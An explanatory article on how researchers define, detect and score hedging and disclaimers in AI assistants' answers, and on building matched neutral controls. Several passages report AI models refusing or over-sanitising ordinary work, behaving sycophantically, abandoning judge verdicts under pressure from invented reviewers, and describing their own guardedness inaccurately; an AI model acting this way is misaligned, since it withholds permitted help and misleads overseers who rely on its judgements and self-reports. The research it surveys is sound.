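# Hedging and disclaimers in AI assistants: general habit or response to the topic

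## What counts as a hedge or a disclaimer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude qualify many of their answers. They write "might" and "it seems", add that they are not doctors, and mention that other people disagree. Linguists have studied some of this language, which they call hedging, for half a century. AI researchers also use the word, often more loosely. These researchers care about such phrases because the phrases affect whether people act on an answer and could, in principle, warn them when it may be wrong.

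Suppose someone asks an assistant whether it is safe to take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. A plain answer would be "Yes, adults can take both at the normal doses." A qualified answer would be "It's probably fine for most adults, though ibuprofen can cause trouble for people with stomach ulcers. I'm not a doctor, so please check with a pharmacist." *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a question about the capital of Mauritania. The plain answer is "It's Nouakchott" and the qualified one is "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott."

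Both answers about Mauritania name the right city, but people treat them differently. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants the opening words of an assistant's replies to hard questions about capital cities. Participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, but chose to look the answer up themselves about 90% of the time when the opening words expressed doubt.

Most people would expect more caution in an answer about painkillers than in one about the capital of Mauritania, and many would want it. But the cautious painkiller answer alone doesn't show why the model produced it. The model may write that way about everything, including capital cities, or something about medicine may prompt the caution. Asking it a thousand more health questions would not show which explanation is right, because the model would answer them cautiously in either case.

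### Five kinds of qualification, and refusal

The qualified painkiller answer contains four different things, which studies often put under one name.

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "probably". "Perhaps", "it seems" and "I think" are usually hedges too. Hedges are a type of epistemic marker, an expression that shows how sure the speaker is. Zhou and colleagues divide epistemic markers into weakeners, which include hedges, and strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain".

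A disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor," states a limit of the speaker or the answer without weakening any particular claim. A referral, such as "Check with a pharmacist," is advice about what to do next. It doesn't have to express doubt, since a pharmacologist who was certain about the drugs could still give it.

Whether a study counts referrals as disclaimers can change its result. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, searched medical answers for phrases like "I am not qualified to give medical advice" but excluded suggestions to consult a physician because these don't explicitly state the model's limits. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, put mental health questions to 41 models and collected 35,055 responses. They used a language model to record separately whether each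 response recommended professional consultation and whether it included an AI or medical disclaimer. An answer that ends "please talk to a therapist" without mentioning the model's limits would meet only the first criterion. It would count as containing a disclaimer if the two criteria were combined, but not under Sharma and colleagues' definition.

The remark about stomach ulcers is a balancing caveat, a qualification that introduces an opposing view or consideration. In answers about politics, it tends to take the form "critics of the policy argue that...". Some balancing caveats are padding, but others give readers information they badly need, as this one does for a person with an ulcer, so a high count of them doesn't prove that an assistant is being evasive.

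A content warning, the one kind missing from the painkiller answer, is a notice that what follows may distress the reader, such as "This story contains violence." It has no bearing on whether anything in the answer is true.

Published definitions of hedging cut across these lines. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses a five-point hedging scale whose definition takes in opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats all at once, and *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, applies the same definition to answers in several languages. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) goes the other way, with a list of twelve entries such as "might", "perhaps", "seem" and "unclear". Consider the answer "Supporters say the tax cuts emissions. Opponents say it hurts poor households." It contains none of the twelve, so the word list would record no hedging.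 On the five-point scale it would score high, because it gives two perspectives and no position. (How researchers apply such lists and scales, and how reliably, is a separate matter.)

A hedging rate is the share of responses that contain at least one hedge, disclaimer or balancing caveat. The rate means little unless readers know which of the three it counts. Referrals and content warnings need separate counts.

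Refusal differs from all five because it declines the task. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies responses by whether they deliver all of what the user asked for, a recognisable part of it, or none. It ignores whether the response is worded as a refusal, since models sometimes do the task after producing a refusal statement, or do the reverse. Under this scheme, apologies, hedges and statements such as "as an AI" are additions to a refusal, never the refusal itself.

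Their data also suggest that hedges and refusals seldom occur together. Human coders read 100 responses to harmful requests and judged 77 to be refusals. They found no hedge that softened the refusal in any of the 77. The requests were harmful by design, so milder subjects might give a different result. But if a model refuses most questions on a subject, counting hedges across all its responses could make it look less cautious on that subject than on others.

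### From fuzzy categories to weakened commitment

The linguistic term "hedge" goes back to the linguist George Lakoff, and at first it had little to do with doubt. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, described hedges as "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He started from an experiment by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider, whose subjects ranked animals by how well they matched the ideal of a bird. Robins came first, chickens lower, penguins lower still, and bats near the bottom. Lakoff inferred that "a chicken is a bird" is true to a degree, and used the mathematics of fuzzy sets to express this. Membership in a fuzzy set can take any value from 0 to 1, instead of being all or nothing. In Lakoff's illustration, a man of 5 feet 7 inches is tall to degree 0.3 and one of 5 feet 11 inches to degree 0.8.

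In Lakoff's account, a hedge changes how well a category fits each thing it might describe. "Sort of tall" fits men of middling height best and stops fitting men who are really tall. "Sort of a bird" is false of a robin, which is fully a bird, and close to true of a chicken. Lakoff's list also includes "very" and "strictly speaking", which sharpen a category, but hardly anyone who counts hedges in AI output today would include those two.

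Later writers shifted the focus from the category to the speaker. *Hedging*, a survey essay from Viadrina, a German university, credits the clearest version of this idea to Prince, Frader and Bosk, who studied how physicians talk to one another. They distinguished approximators, which make the content vaguer ("His feet were sort of blue"), from shields, which leave the content unchanged but lower the speaker's commitment to it ("I think his feet were blue"). The essay sides with a critic of this distinction, the linguist John Skelton, who thought it held up only in the abstract and described sentences on a page better than language in use.

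In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) use "hedge" only for expressions that weaken commitment, which is also the sense that matters for AI assistants. They divide hedges into attitudinal hedges, which report a weak attitude ("Jane left the party, I think"), and evidential hedges, which point to a weak source of evidence ("Jane reportedly left the party").

They also show why hedges can't be identified from the words alone. "Jane probably left the party" is a hedged answer to "Who left the party?" As an answer to "Who probably left the party?", the same sentence is not hedged, because "probably" is part of the content. Such cases are common in medicine. In "smokers are more likely to develop lung cancer", "likely" is part of a claim that the speaker fully commits to. A simple word count would record a hedge there, and could make health answers look more hesitant than they are.

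Benton and van Elswyk observe that a hedge clashes with a claim to know, as in "Jane left the party, perhaps; indeed, I know this." They explain the clash by saying that a hedge conveys that the speaker does not know. This observation gives a rough test for telling hedges from disclaimers. In the painkiller example, "Perhaps they are safe together; indeed, I know they are" sounds just as odd, but "I'm not a doctor, but I know they are safe together" sounds fine. The disclaimer passes because it doesn't weaken the claim itself, which is a fair reason for counting it separately.

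### Hedging without doubt

That explanation fits careful, literal speech, but people also hedge when they have no doubt. According to Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory, which the Viadrina essay summarises, hedges mainly protect face, the self-image that a blunt remark can damage. Janet Holmes found that women often used them to signal solidarity with their listener. Hedges also protect speakers, who can say "perhaps" and later claim that the suggestion was only tentative.

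Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, gives three reasons why researchers hedge in academic writing: to state exactly how far the evidence goes, to limit the damage if they turn out to be wrong, and to show respect for readers who must judge the claim. Hyland adds that it is often impossible to attribute a given hedge to just one of these reasons.

Hyland's counts also show that people hedge more on some subjects than on others. In 56 research articles from eight disciplines, marketing papers had 20 hedges per thousand words, philosophy papers 18.5 and physics papers 9.6. The fields also differ in their readers, and Hyland attributes the gap partly to this, since physicists share more background and can leave more unsaid. In a second comparison, research articles had almost three times as many hedges as university textbooks in the same three disciplines. The textbook writers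 were presenting accepted facts to students, while the article writers had to persuade experts who might object.

A language model can soften the wording of a judgement without changing the judgement. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, took comments from an online forum telling people that they had behaved badly, and had a language model rewrite them in a more receptive style, which includes hedging claims, acknowledging the other side and stressing points of agreement. The rewritten comments kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases. Because the rewriting changed several features at once, the experiment does not isolate the effect of hedging.

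Readers and language models may take hedged phrasing as doubt even when it is only a manner of speaking. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote two answers with the same content to each of 100 job interview questions, one hedged and one confident. Seven language models, acting as interviewers with a five-point scoring guide, gave the hedged answers an average of 2.61 and the confident ones 3.28.

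The word "probably" in a model's answer may not reflect the model's own uncertainty. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that computational work on hedging has not separated performed hesitancy from genuine expressions of uncertainty. Even a sincere hedge doesn't convey an exact level of confidence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked ten English speakers what range of confidence various phrases conveyed, and the ranges were on average 23 percentage points wide. Calibration is the match between expressed confidence and how often answers are correct, so testing it requires knowing which answers were right, which a hedging rate doesn't show.

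### General habit and topic effect

A hedging rate can help answer the question about the painkillers and Mauritania. A model's general habit is how much it hedges on neutral questions, whatever their subject. Its topic effect is how much more it hedges on a topic than on matched neutral controls, which are questions like the test question in form, length, difficulty and kind of answer but without the topic under study. A question about the capital of Mauritania is a poor control for one about painkillers. "Is it all right to wash cotton and linen together?" is a closer match, because it also asks for a yes or no about combining two household things.

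A model can have a general habit, a topic effect, both or neither. The table gives invented results for four models, each answering 100 neutral questions and 100 questions on the topic.

| | No topic effect | Topic effect |
|---|---|---|
| No general habit | Neutral: 2 hedged, 98 not. Topic: 2 hedged, 98 not. | Neutral: 2 hedged, 98 not. Topic: 60 hedged, 40 not. |
| General habit | Neutral: 60 hedged, 40 not. Topic: 60 hedged, 40 not. | Neutral: 60 hedged, 40 not. Topic: 90 hedged, 10 not. |

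Two of these models hedge on 60 of the 100 topic questions, but only one does so because of the topic. The other would hedge as often anyway. Without neutral questions, a study could not distinguish between them. A model can also hedge less on the topic than elsewhere. Both quantities are based on comparing topic questions with neutral ones, though their formulas need some care.

Each kind of qualification needs its own version of the table. A model might say "I think" on every subject but add disclaimers only on medicine. Its hedging would then be a general habit, while its disclaimers would show a topic effect. Counting only the exact phrase "I'm not a doctor" will show a topic effect for almost any model that uses it, because the phrase doesn't fit an answer about laundry. A fairer count would also include equivalent disclaimers for other topics, such as "I can't see the care labels" for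 laundry.

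## How hedging is detected and scored

The qualified answer about painkillers quoted earlier shows how scoring works: "It's probably fine for most adults, though ibuprofen can cause trouble for people with stomach ulcers. I'm not a doctor, so please check with a pharmacist." Researchers have four main ways to score hedging in a text like this. They search it for listed phrases, have a language model copy the hedging markers out of each sentence, have a language model grade the whole answer against a rubric, or rate how decisive it sounds. The methods give this answer different scores, and so do different versions of the same method.

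### Phrase lists

The simplest method is to have a program search an answer for words or phrases on a list. In the painkiller answer, the twelve-entry list from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* matches one hedge, "probably". So does the 18-phrase list that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied to language models' forum replies in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*. *Who Flips?* (2026), which tests whether models abandon their answers when someone argues back, has a list of 25 that includes "though" and "however" but not "probably". That list also gives a count of one, but the word it matches is "though". None of the three lists picks up the disclaimer or the referral.

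Longer lists can include words that aren't hedges. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) uses 70 phrases, including "relatively" and "somewhat", which often describe an amount without expressing doubt. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) combines two earlier sources into a list of 536 terms. Three reviewers judged that 46 of these, such as "definitely", make a statement more certain and that 104, such as "atypical", make no difference, so more than a quarter of the list were not hedges.

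Hedge counts also depend on how a program matches words. A program that searches for a string of letters anywhere in the text, as in *Who Flips?*, will find "but" inside "contribute" and "though" inside "thought". Regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the text to find, can avoid this by marking where words begin and end. In the pattern `\bseem\w*\b`, from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, `\b` marks the edge of a word and `\w*` allows any further letters, so it matches "seems" and "seemingly".

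The same study does not count a match if a negation such as "not" or "no" comes within the three words before it. In answers to yes-or-no questions, it would therefore count "probably" in "Yes, it's probably safe" but not in "No, it probably isn't safe". Answers on a subject where the right answer is usually no would look less hedged than they are.

The main weakness of a hedge list is that nobody can complete it, and better rules don't fix that. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) tested a hedge list on expert-annotated sentences from biomedical papers, encyclopedias and news. Its precision, the share of its matches that were real hedges, was 0.89, but its recall, the share of real hedges that it found, was only 0.66. A similar list for negation reached a recall of 0.94, because English has few ways of saying "not".

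Kwon then wrote hedged and second-hand claims in wording that the list didn't cover, and added forty terms to catch them. Recall on those examples rose from 25% to 92%. On a second set of similar examples, written afterwards, recall was 14%. That figure is rough because the set had only fourteen cases, but the drop is too large for the small sample to explain. People wrote the annotated sentences, so results on them don't show how well such a list would do on assistants' answers.

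### Markers sentence by sentence

Instead of using a word list, a language model can read one sentence at a time and copy out the words that weaken it. Kwon also tried this, discarding any reply that quoted words missing from the sentence. On 200 sentences, the model found 79% of the hedges and the list found 62%, with almost equal precision.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used a similar method to study whether models' uncertainty markers match their confidence. A program split each response into sentences, and a language model extracted the markers and standardized them. On 300 samples that the researchers annotated by hand, the language model had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.0.

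In the painkiller answer, this method should flag "probably" in the first sentence and nothing in the second. Like phrase lists, it misses most disclaimers and balancing caveats.

Liu and Cohan also discarded every sentence with more than one marker, and every marker that a model used fewer than ten times. This suited their purpose, because they needed to tie each marker to one level of confidence. In a study of how much models hedge, excluding sentences with more than one marker would remove heavily hedged sentences such as "I think it might possibly be fine".

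### Rubrics and ratings of decisiveness

An LLM judge, a language model that scores responses against a written rubric, can detect caveats and disclaimers that contain none of the listed words. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), an experiment on how prompt wording affects hedging, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score responses from 0 to 4. A direct answer gets 0, one minor qualifier gets 1, several hedging phrases get 2, and an answer that avoids commitment gets 4. The painkiller answer would probably get 2. It would probably get 3 on the five-point scale in *Jagged Judges*, where 3 is for a response with multiple caveats but a clear position.

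There is some evidence that a model's reading is worth the extra cost. Isley and colleagues compared two automatic measures of receptiveness, a style in which hedging is one ingredient. The version with a language model scoring the ingredients had a correlation of 0.48 with people's ratings, against 0.34 for a version that counted words. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.)

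A single score doesn't show what produced it. The painkiller answer's score of 2 combines "probably", the ulcer warning and the disclaimer without distinguishing between them. The score also doesn't show whether a qualification was useful. In *Demands Are All You Need*, one answer said that water boils at 100°C at sea level but that this varies with atmospheric pressure. It scored 1 for hedging, although the addition is correct.

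Hedging can also be measured in reverse, by rating how decisive the text sounds. In *MetaFaith* (2025), a language model extracts each assertion from a response and rates its decisiveness from 0 to 1. "It's probably fine for most adults" might get 0.7. "Ibuprofen can cause trouble for people with stomach ulcers" would get close to 1, because nothing in it is tentative. The ulcer caveat would raise the answer's average decisiveness, even though a hedging rubric would score the answer as more hedged for including it.

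Answers that dodge the question are a bigger problem. The scoring prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives an answer that "punts the question" a decisiveness score of 1.0, and *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also gives such answers the maximum. "Please ask your pharmacist about that" would score as fully decisive. This may be reasonable in a study of overconfidence, since an answer with no claims can't be overconfident, but it is backwards in a study of caution. Such a study needs to count dodges separately, as it does refusals.

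The ratings also depend on what the judge is told about particular phrases. The judge's prompt in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* ranks "chances are slight" as more assertive than "highly unlikely", which many readers would dispute. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead collects up to 180 ratings from language models for each expression, across 20 sentences, and fits a curve to them, which preserves the disagreement about what a phrase conveys.

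### Per response, per word or per claim

Once the hedges have a count, the researcher must choose what to divide it by, and that choice can reverse a result. Suppose that an answer makes *n* claims and that each has an independent chance *p* of carrying a hedge. The chance that the answer contains at least one hedge is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

which rises with the number of claims. The table applies this to two invented models.

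| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 4 | 20 |
| Words per answer | 60 | 300 |
| Share of claims with a hedge | 5% | 2.5% |
| Share of answers with at least one hedge | 19% | 40% |
| Hedges per 100 words | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The model with long answers is half as likely to hedge any given claim, but twice as many of its answers contain a hedge. Answer length can distort comparisons between topics in the same way. If a model writes three paragraphs about painkillers and one line about Mauritania, the share of hedged responses could be higher for medicine even if the model is no more likely to hedge any given medical claim.

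Zhang and colleagues searched for hedges in both the full replies and the final paragraphs of several versions of Llama, Meta's open model. For Meta's own version, 40.2% of full replies and 37.6% of final paragraphs contained a hedge, but the full replies had about half as many hedges per thousand characters (0.5 against 1.04). Another version, trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, hedged in 22.2% of its final paragraphs and 93.3% of its full replies, because the full replies included its reasoning. Including the reasoning in the search can therefore affect the measured hedging rate more than the choice of model does.

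Counting hedges and counting the answers that contain one can give opposite results, even after adjusting for length. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares preferred and rejected answers with such an adjustment. The preferred answers had slightly more hedges in total (3,032 against 2,977), but a slightly smaller share of them contained any hedge (45.9% against 47.1%). Both gaps are too small to matter, but a researcher who reported only one measure could describe either group as more hedged, depending on the measure chosen.

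The natural measure for disclaimers is the share of responses that contain one, because a single "I'm not a doctor" covers a whole answer. A rate per word would fall as the answer grew, even though the disclaimer stayed the same. For hedges, a rate per claim comes closest to measuring commitment, but it takes the most work because someone has to decide where each claim begins and ends.

### How well judges agree

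The simplest check on a judge is how often it agrees with another judge or with a person. But this rate can be misleadingly high when one label is rare. Suppose two judges each find disclaimers in 5 of 100 answers, but never in the same answer. They agree on the other 90, so their agreement rate is 90%, even though they never agree that an answer contains a disclaimer.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

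κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the two judges above, *p*ₑ is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05.

In *The Public Discourse Corpus (PDC)* (2026), two language models labelled 1,863 public statements by how committed the speaker sounded. They agreed on 72.5%, but kappa was 0.53, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 41%. Kappa varied by subject and was lowest, at 0.46, for statements by academics. If labelling is less reliable on some subjects than on others, measured differences in hedging between subjects may partly reflect labelling errors.

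Refusals are much easier to agree on than disclaimers. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, had three language models judge translations and summaries of Swiss court rulings. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among three or more raters, was about 0.98 for refusals and between 0.75 and 0.80 for disclaimers. A refusal usually replaces the whole answer, whereas a disclaimer may be half a sentence in an otherwise normal one. The researchers took the majority vote, which removed disclaimers that only one judge had reported. They also tried to score whether models had sanitised the text, but dropped this because the judges couldn't do it consistently.

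Human reviewers don't agree perfectly on hedging language either. The three who sorted the 536 terms reached a kappa of 0.72, even though they saw the terms in a list, without the complications of a full answer.

A phrase list validated on one group of models may not work on another. Zhang and colleagues compared their 18-phrase list with an LLM judge on three sets of replies. Agreement (kappa) was 0.70 for four ordinary chat models from different companies, 0.38 for four versions of Llama and 0.14 for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

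In *Demands Are All You Need*, GPT-4o-mini scored responses on a 0 to 4 rubric. One person rescored 100 responses and matched its scores exactly on 67% and within one point on 92%. The 92% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the average score in the experiment was about 0.9, and a person who gave every response a 1 would be within one point of every 0, 1 and 2. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the three models tested, so it scored its own answers.

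*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports how closely graders agreed on models' overall scores. It scored six models by how often their political answers acknowledged opposing perspectives. Scores assigned by Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.76 with those assigned by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.89 with those assigned by another Claude model. With only six models, one unusual score can shift such a correlation considerably. The correlation is also weak evidence of agreement on individual responses, since two graders can disagree about many of them and still rank the models alike.

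The graders disagreed partly because they applied the same instructions differently. Anthropic examined cases where they diverged on a separate measure, whether a model treats both political sides equally well. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a reply that only called the issue complex and noted that people disagree, while Claude marked it down for not engaging with the request.

### The view inside a rubric

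Rubrics also differ in whether they treat qualification as a fault. *Jagged Judges* gives its highest hedging score to a response that is "non-committal or overly balanced". Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives looks for much the same features, including "however" and "although" statements, but treats them as signs that a model has considered the other side.

Under the hedging rubric in *Jagged Judges*, the judge must also ignore the conversation before the response. But one of the study's four types of prompt is a request to evaluate the evidence for and against a political position. A model that follows this prompt has to present opposing arguments, which count as hedging under the rubric.

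Isley and colleagues found the same conflict in moral advice. Hedging raises a response's score on measures of receptiveness, but measures of social sycophancy, meaning excessive eagerness to please, penalise overlapping features such as indirectness and validation. Among responses that told people they were in the wrong, the two scores correlated at 0.64. In a separate experiment, people preferred the more receptive versions of the same advice.

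### When someone challenges the judge

*Jagged Judges* tests how stable judges' verdicts are. Nine models scored 100 political responses for hedging, once as "hedged" or "not hedged" and once on the five-point scale. The researchers then challenged each verdict for up to ten turns. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed, averaged over the judges. On the five-point scale, a verdict counts as changed after a challenge if it moves by at least two points.

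| What the judge received | Hedged or not | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| The same request again | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| "Are you sure?" | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| A counterargument | 30.1 | 11.3 |
| The opinion of an invented expert | 39.1 | 16.1 |
| Three invented reviewers who all disagreed | 54.0 | 31.6 |
| Another model adapting its arguments | 64.0 | 71.9 |

The last row counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded. Judges also varied widely around these averages. Across all the challenges, GPT-5.2 kept 88.5% of its verdicts on the two-way scale and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 12.5%.

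Most studies never challenge their judges' verdicts, so these numbers aren't error rates for ordinary scoring. They do suggest that giving the same verdict repeatedly is weak evidence of a judge's reliability. These judges almost always gave the same verdict ten times out of ten, yet they still changed verdicts when challenged by reviewers who didn't exist. Agreement among the nine judges before any challenge was a better sign, since verdicts with a larger majority tended to change less often.

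The scale also affected the direction of the changes. On the two-way scale, 87.5% of changes were towards "hedged", but on the five-point scale only 27.8% were towards more hedging. The researchers suggest that a judge can drift gradually along five points but must jump between two labels. The 87.5% figure depends partly on how many responses the judges first called "not hedged", because only those verdicts could change to "hedged".

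The political responses had no correct hedging scores, so nobody can tell which of the changed verdicts were improvements. On the study's five other datasets, which had correct answers, most changes under pressure were for the worse.

The permitted answers can matter just as much when a model judges its own progress. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had a model play a text adventure and declare whether its quest was complete or impossible. The model made one of these two claims in 38 of 40 games, but in only 7 of 40 once it could also answer "incomplete".

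### Asking the model about itself

It would be simpler to ask a model how much it hedges. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether such answers can be trusted. Each of 25 models answered 300 questionnaire items 30 times. The items covered the model's own tendencies, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. Contreras grouped the answers into five traits and compared them with the models' responses to 20 ordinary prompts. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of those responses, and three LLM judges rated all of them.

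The models described themselves consistently from one run to the next, but their descriptions barely correlated with people's ratings (0.09 on average). For guardedness, which covers caution and refusal, the correlation was −0.14, even though people and LLM judges agreed fairly well about which models were guarded (0.63). Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

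The closest match was for verbosity, a trait that includes adding disclaimers and preambles, with a correlation of 0.40. But when Contreras counted the disclaimers in the responses, their correlation with self-reported verbosity was only 0.26. With 25 models, both estimates are so uncertain that there may be no relationship. The 20 prompts may also have given some traits little chance to show.

Checking self-reports against LLM judges may not reveal that they match people's ratings poorly. For responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's.

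## How a matched neutral control is built

The laundry question, "Is it all right to wash cotton and linen together?", is a better control for the painkiller question than the question about the capital of Mauritania. It still isn't a good one, because a wrong answer about painkillers could put someone in hospital, while a wrong answer about laundry would only ruin a shirt. If a model hedges more about painkillers, it may be reacting to the medical topic or only to the danger, and this pair can't separate the two.

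### Matching one question

Before writing a control for a test question such as "Can I take ibuprofen and paracetamol on the same day?", a researcher has to list everything apart from the medical topic that might affect how the model words its answer.

The form of the question is among the most important features to match. *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the same content written as questions and as statements. Across three models, statements drew more sycophancy than questions, by 24 percentage points on the grader's scale, and "I believe" drew more than "the user believes". Hedging is different from sycophancy, but phrasing may affect it too. If the test prompt is a first-person question, the control should therefore be one as well.

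The control should also imply the same relationship between the speakers as the test question. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) asked models the same questions in different imagined relationships. The models almost always expressed uncertainty in scenarios such as a citizen addressing a monarch. If a test question mentions the user's worried mother, the control should mention her too.

Both questions should ask for answers of the same length, because longer answers have more room for disclaimers. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to write shorter, plainer Korean. Its answers about investments then included risk disclosures about 22 percentage points less often. When Han set the same length for the original and retrained models, the gap fell to 3 to 5 points for answers of 400 characters or more, and disappeared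 at 200 or fewer. (Han could not confirm afterwards which version of the model had produced which of these answers, so the figures need some caution.)

The answer format has to leave room for a hedge. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of how tags such as "right?" affect 106 models, tells the models to reply only "Yes" or "No". That suits a study of agreement, but it would remove nearly all the hedging from a study of hedging. An instruction such as "Answer in two or three sentences" is safer.

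If experts agree on the answer to the test question, they should also agree on the answer to the control. It also helps if both answers are "yes", because some phrase lists exclude hedges that follow "not".

Difficulty is harder to match by eye, because the questions must be equally difficult for the model. Most people couldn't answer "Which metal do miners extract from sphalerite?", but a current model would probably answer correctly that it is zinc. The researcher can ask the model each question many times, mark the answers, and pair questions that it gets right about equally often.

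Finally, a wrong answer to either question should do similar harm, which rules out questions about laundry. One control that meets these conditions is "Can I use a foam extinguisher on a petrol fire?" Like the test question, it has ten words, is in the first person and has the settled answer "yes". A wrong "yes" could be fatal. There are sensible caveats to add and an obvious expert to consult, so a model that tends to add caveats and referrals has the same opportunity to do so as with the test question.

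The next pair went wrong, and the second row repairs most of the damage.

| | Test question | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Bad pair | Should I stop taking my antidepressants now that I feel well? | Do houseplants need less water in winter? |
| Repaired pair | Should I stop taking my antidepressants now that I feel well? | Should I stop servicing my gas boiler now that it runs well? |

The houseplant question is about a fact, the answer is yes, and nobody gets hurt. The boiler question is a closer match for the antidepressant question because it is about a decision on something that seems to be working, and neglecting a boiler can cause carbon monoxide poisoning. But the right advice about antidepressants depends on how long the person has taken them, whereas a boiler needs its service whoever owns it, so the model has a better reason to qualify the medical answer. The researcher could add the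 missing facts to both questions (the doctor prescribed a year of tablets, the manufacturer specifies a yearly service) or drop the pair.

A study needs dozens of such pairs, and the researcher should choose the medical questions for their content, before seeing any answers. Picking questions because a model hedged on them would bias the test toward finding a topic effect. Wuhrmann and colleagues avoided a similar mistake when selecting court passages by having three language models compare the passages by severity and keeping the 100 most severe, rather than the ones that models refused to process.

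Tight matching makes the questions less realistic, so a researcher who matches every feature may learn mostly about questions that few people ask. Few people ask an assistant about foam extinguishers, for example. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), which tests how conversation history affects factual answers, pads some conversations with filler to equalise their length, and acknowledges that the result doesn't reproduce natural dialogue.

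### Why one neutral set is not enough

The medical questions people ask are often hard, disputed and dangerous at once. Political questions are usually disputed too. If a model hedges more on medical and political questions than on trivia, the topic is only one of several possible reasons.

*Demands Are All You Need* compares 50 questions with verifiable answers, such as "Who wrote Hamlet?", with 50 on matters of opinion, such as "Should social media be regulated?" With no added instructions about tone, the average hedging scores were 0.07 and 1.59 on a scale from 0 to 4. But the two sets aren't paired. They differ in subject, in whether an answer exists, in how much people argue about it, and often in grammatical form. The sets are adequate for the study's purpose, which was to test how demanding wording affects hedging, but they can't show that social media, or any other topic, causes hedging.

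To separate the explanations, a study of medicine needs several neutral sets, each with one awkward feature.

| Set | Medical question | Neutral control | Explanation the set tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | In what year did Alexander Fleming discover penicillin? | In what year did Clyde Tombaugh discover Pluto? | The model hedges on everything |
| Hard | Which enzyme does the drug allopurinol block? | Which metal do miners extract from sphalerite? | It hedges when it may be wrong |
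| Contested | Did Columbus's crew bring syphilis to Europe? | Did human hunters wipe out the mammoths? | It hedges when experts disagree |
| High-stakes | Can I take ibuprofen and paracetamol on the same day? | Can I use a foam extinguisher on a petrol fire? | It hedges when a mistake could hurt someone |

(The hard pair would need replacing with something harder if the model gets both right every time.)

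Suppose a model hedges on 60% of the high-stakes medical questions and 5% of the easy neutral ones. If it hedges on only 8% of the high-stakes neutral questions, such as those about petrol fires, danger alone can't explain the gap. If it hedges on 58% of them, danger alone could explain almost all of it, but this result is less informative because the model might have learned separate habits for medicine and for fire.

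The medical questions matter as much as the neutral ones. Questions about the discovery of penicillin, for example, are medical but harmless. If a model answers "1928" and adds "please consult a doctor", it is reacting to the subject, or at least to the vocabulary. Writing harmless medical questions is often easier than finding dangerous questions about neutral subjects, and a study that does both can compare the two sets of results.

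Four sets still leave combinations untested. A model might hedge little on questions that are only difficult or only dangerous, but heavily on questions that are both. Testing every combination of difficulty, disagreement and danger would take eight neutral sets, and most studies don't have the resources to fill them all well. The best compromise is probably to keep the four simple sets and add one with the same mix of features as the real medical questions.

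A more basic objection to matching is that danger is a large part of what makes medicine a sensitive topic, so a researcher who chooses an equally dangerous control may be removing the thing under study. I think this objection holds for some questions but not others.

The objection holds when the aim is to measure how cautious an assistant is with patients, which calls for the questions patients ask, with the danger left in. Matching matters when the aim is to find out why the assistant is cautious. A model that reacts to danger should also be cautious about non-medical hazards such as petrol, while one that reacts to medical words will be cautious even when asked what year penicillin was discovered.

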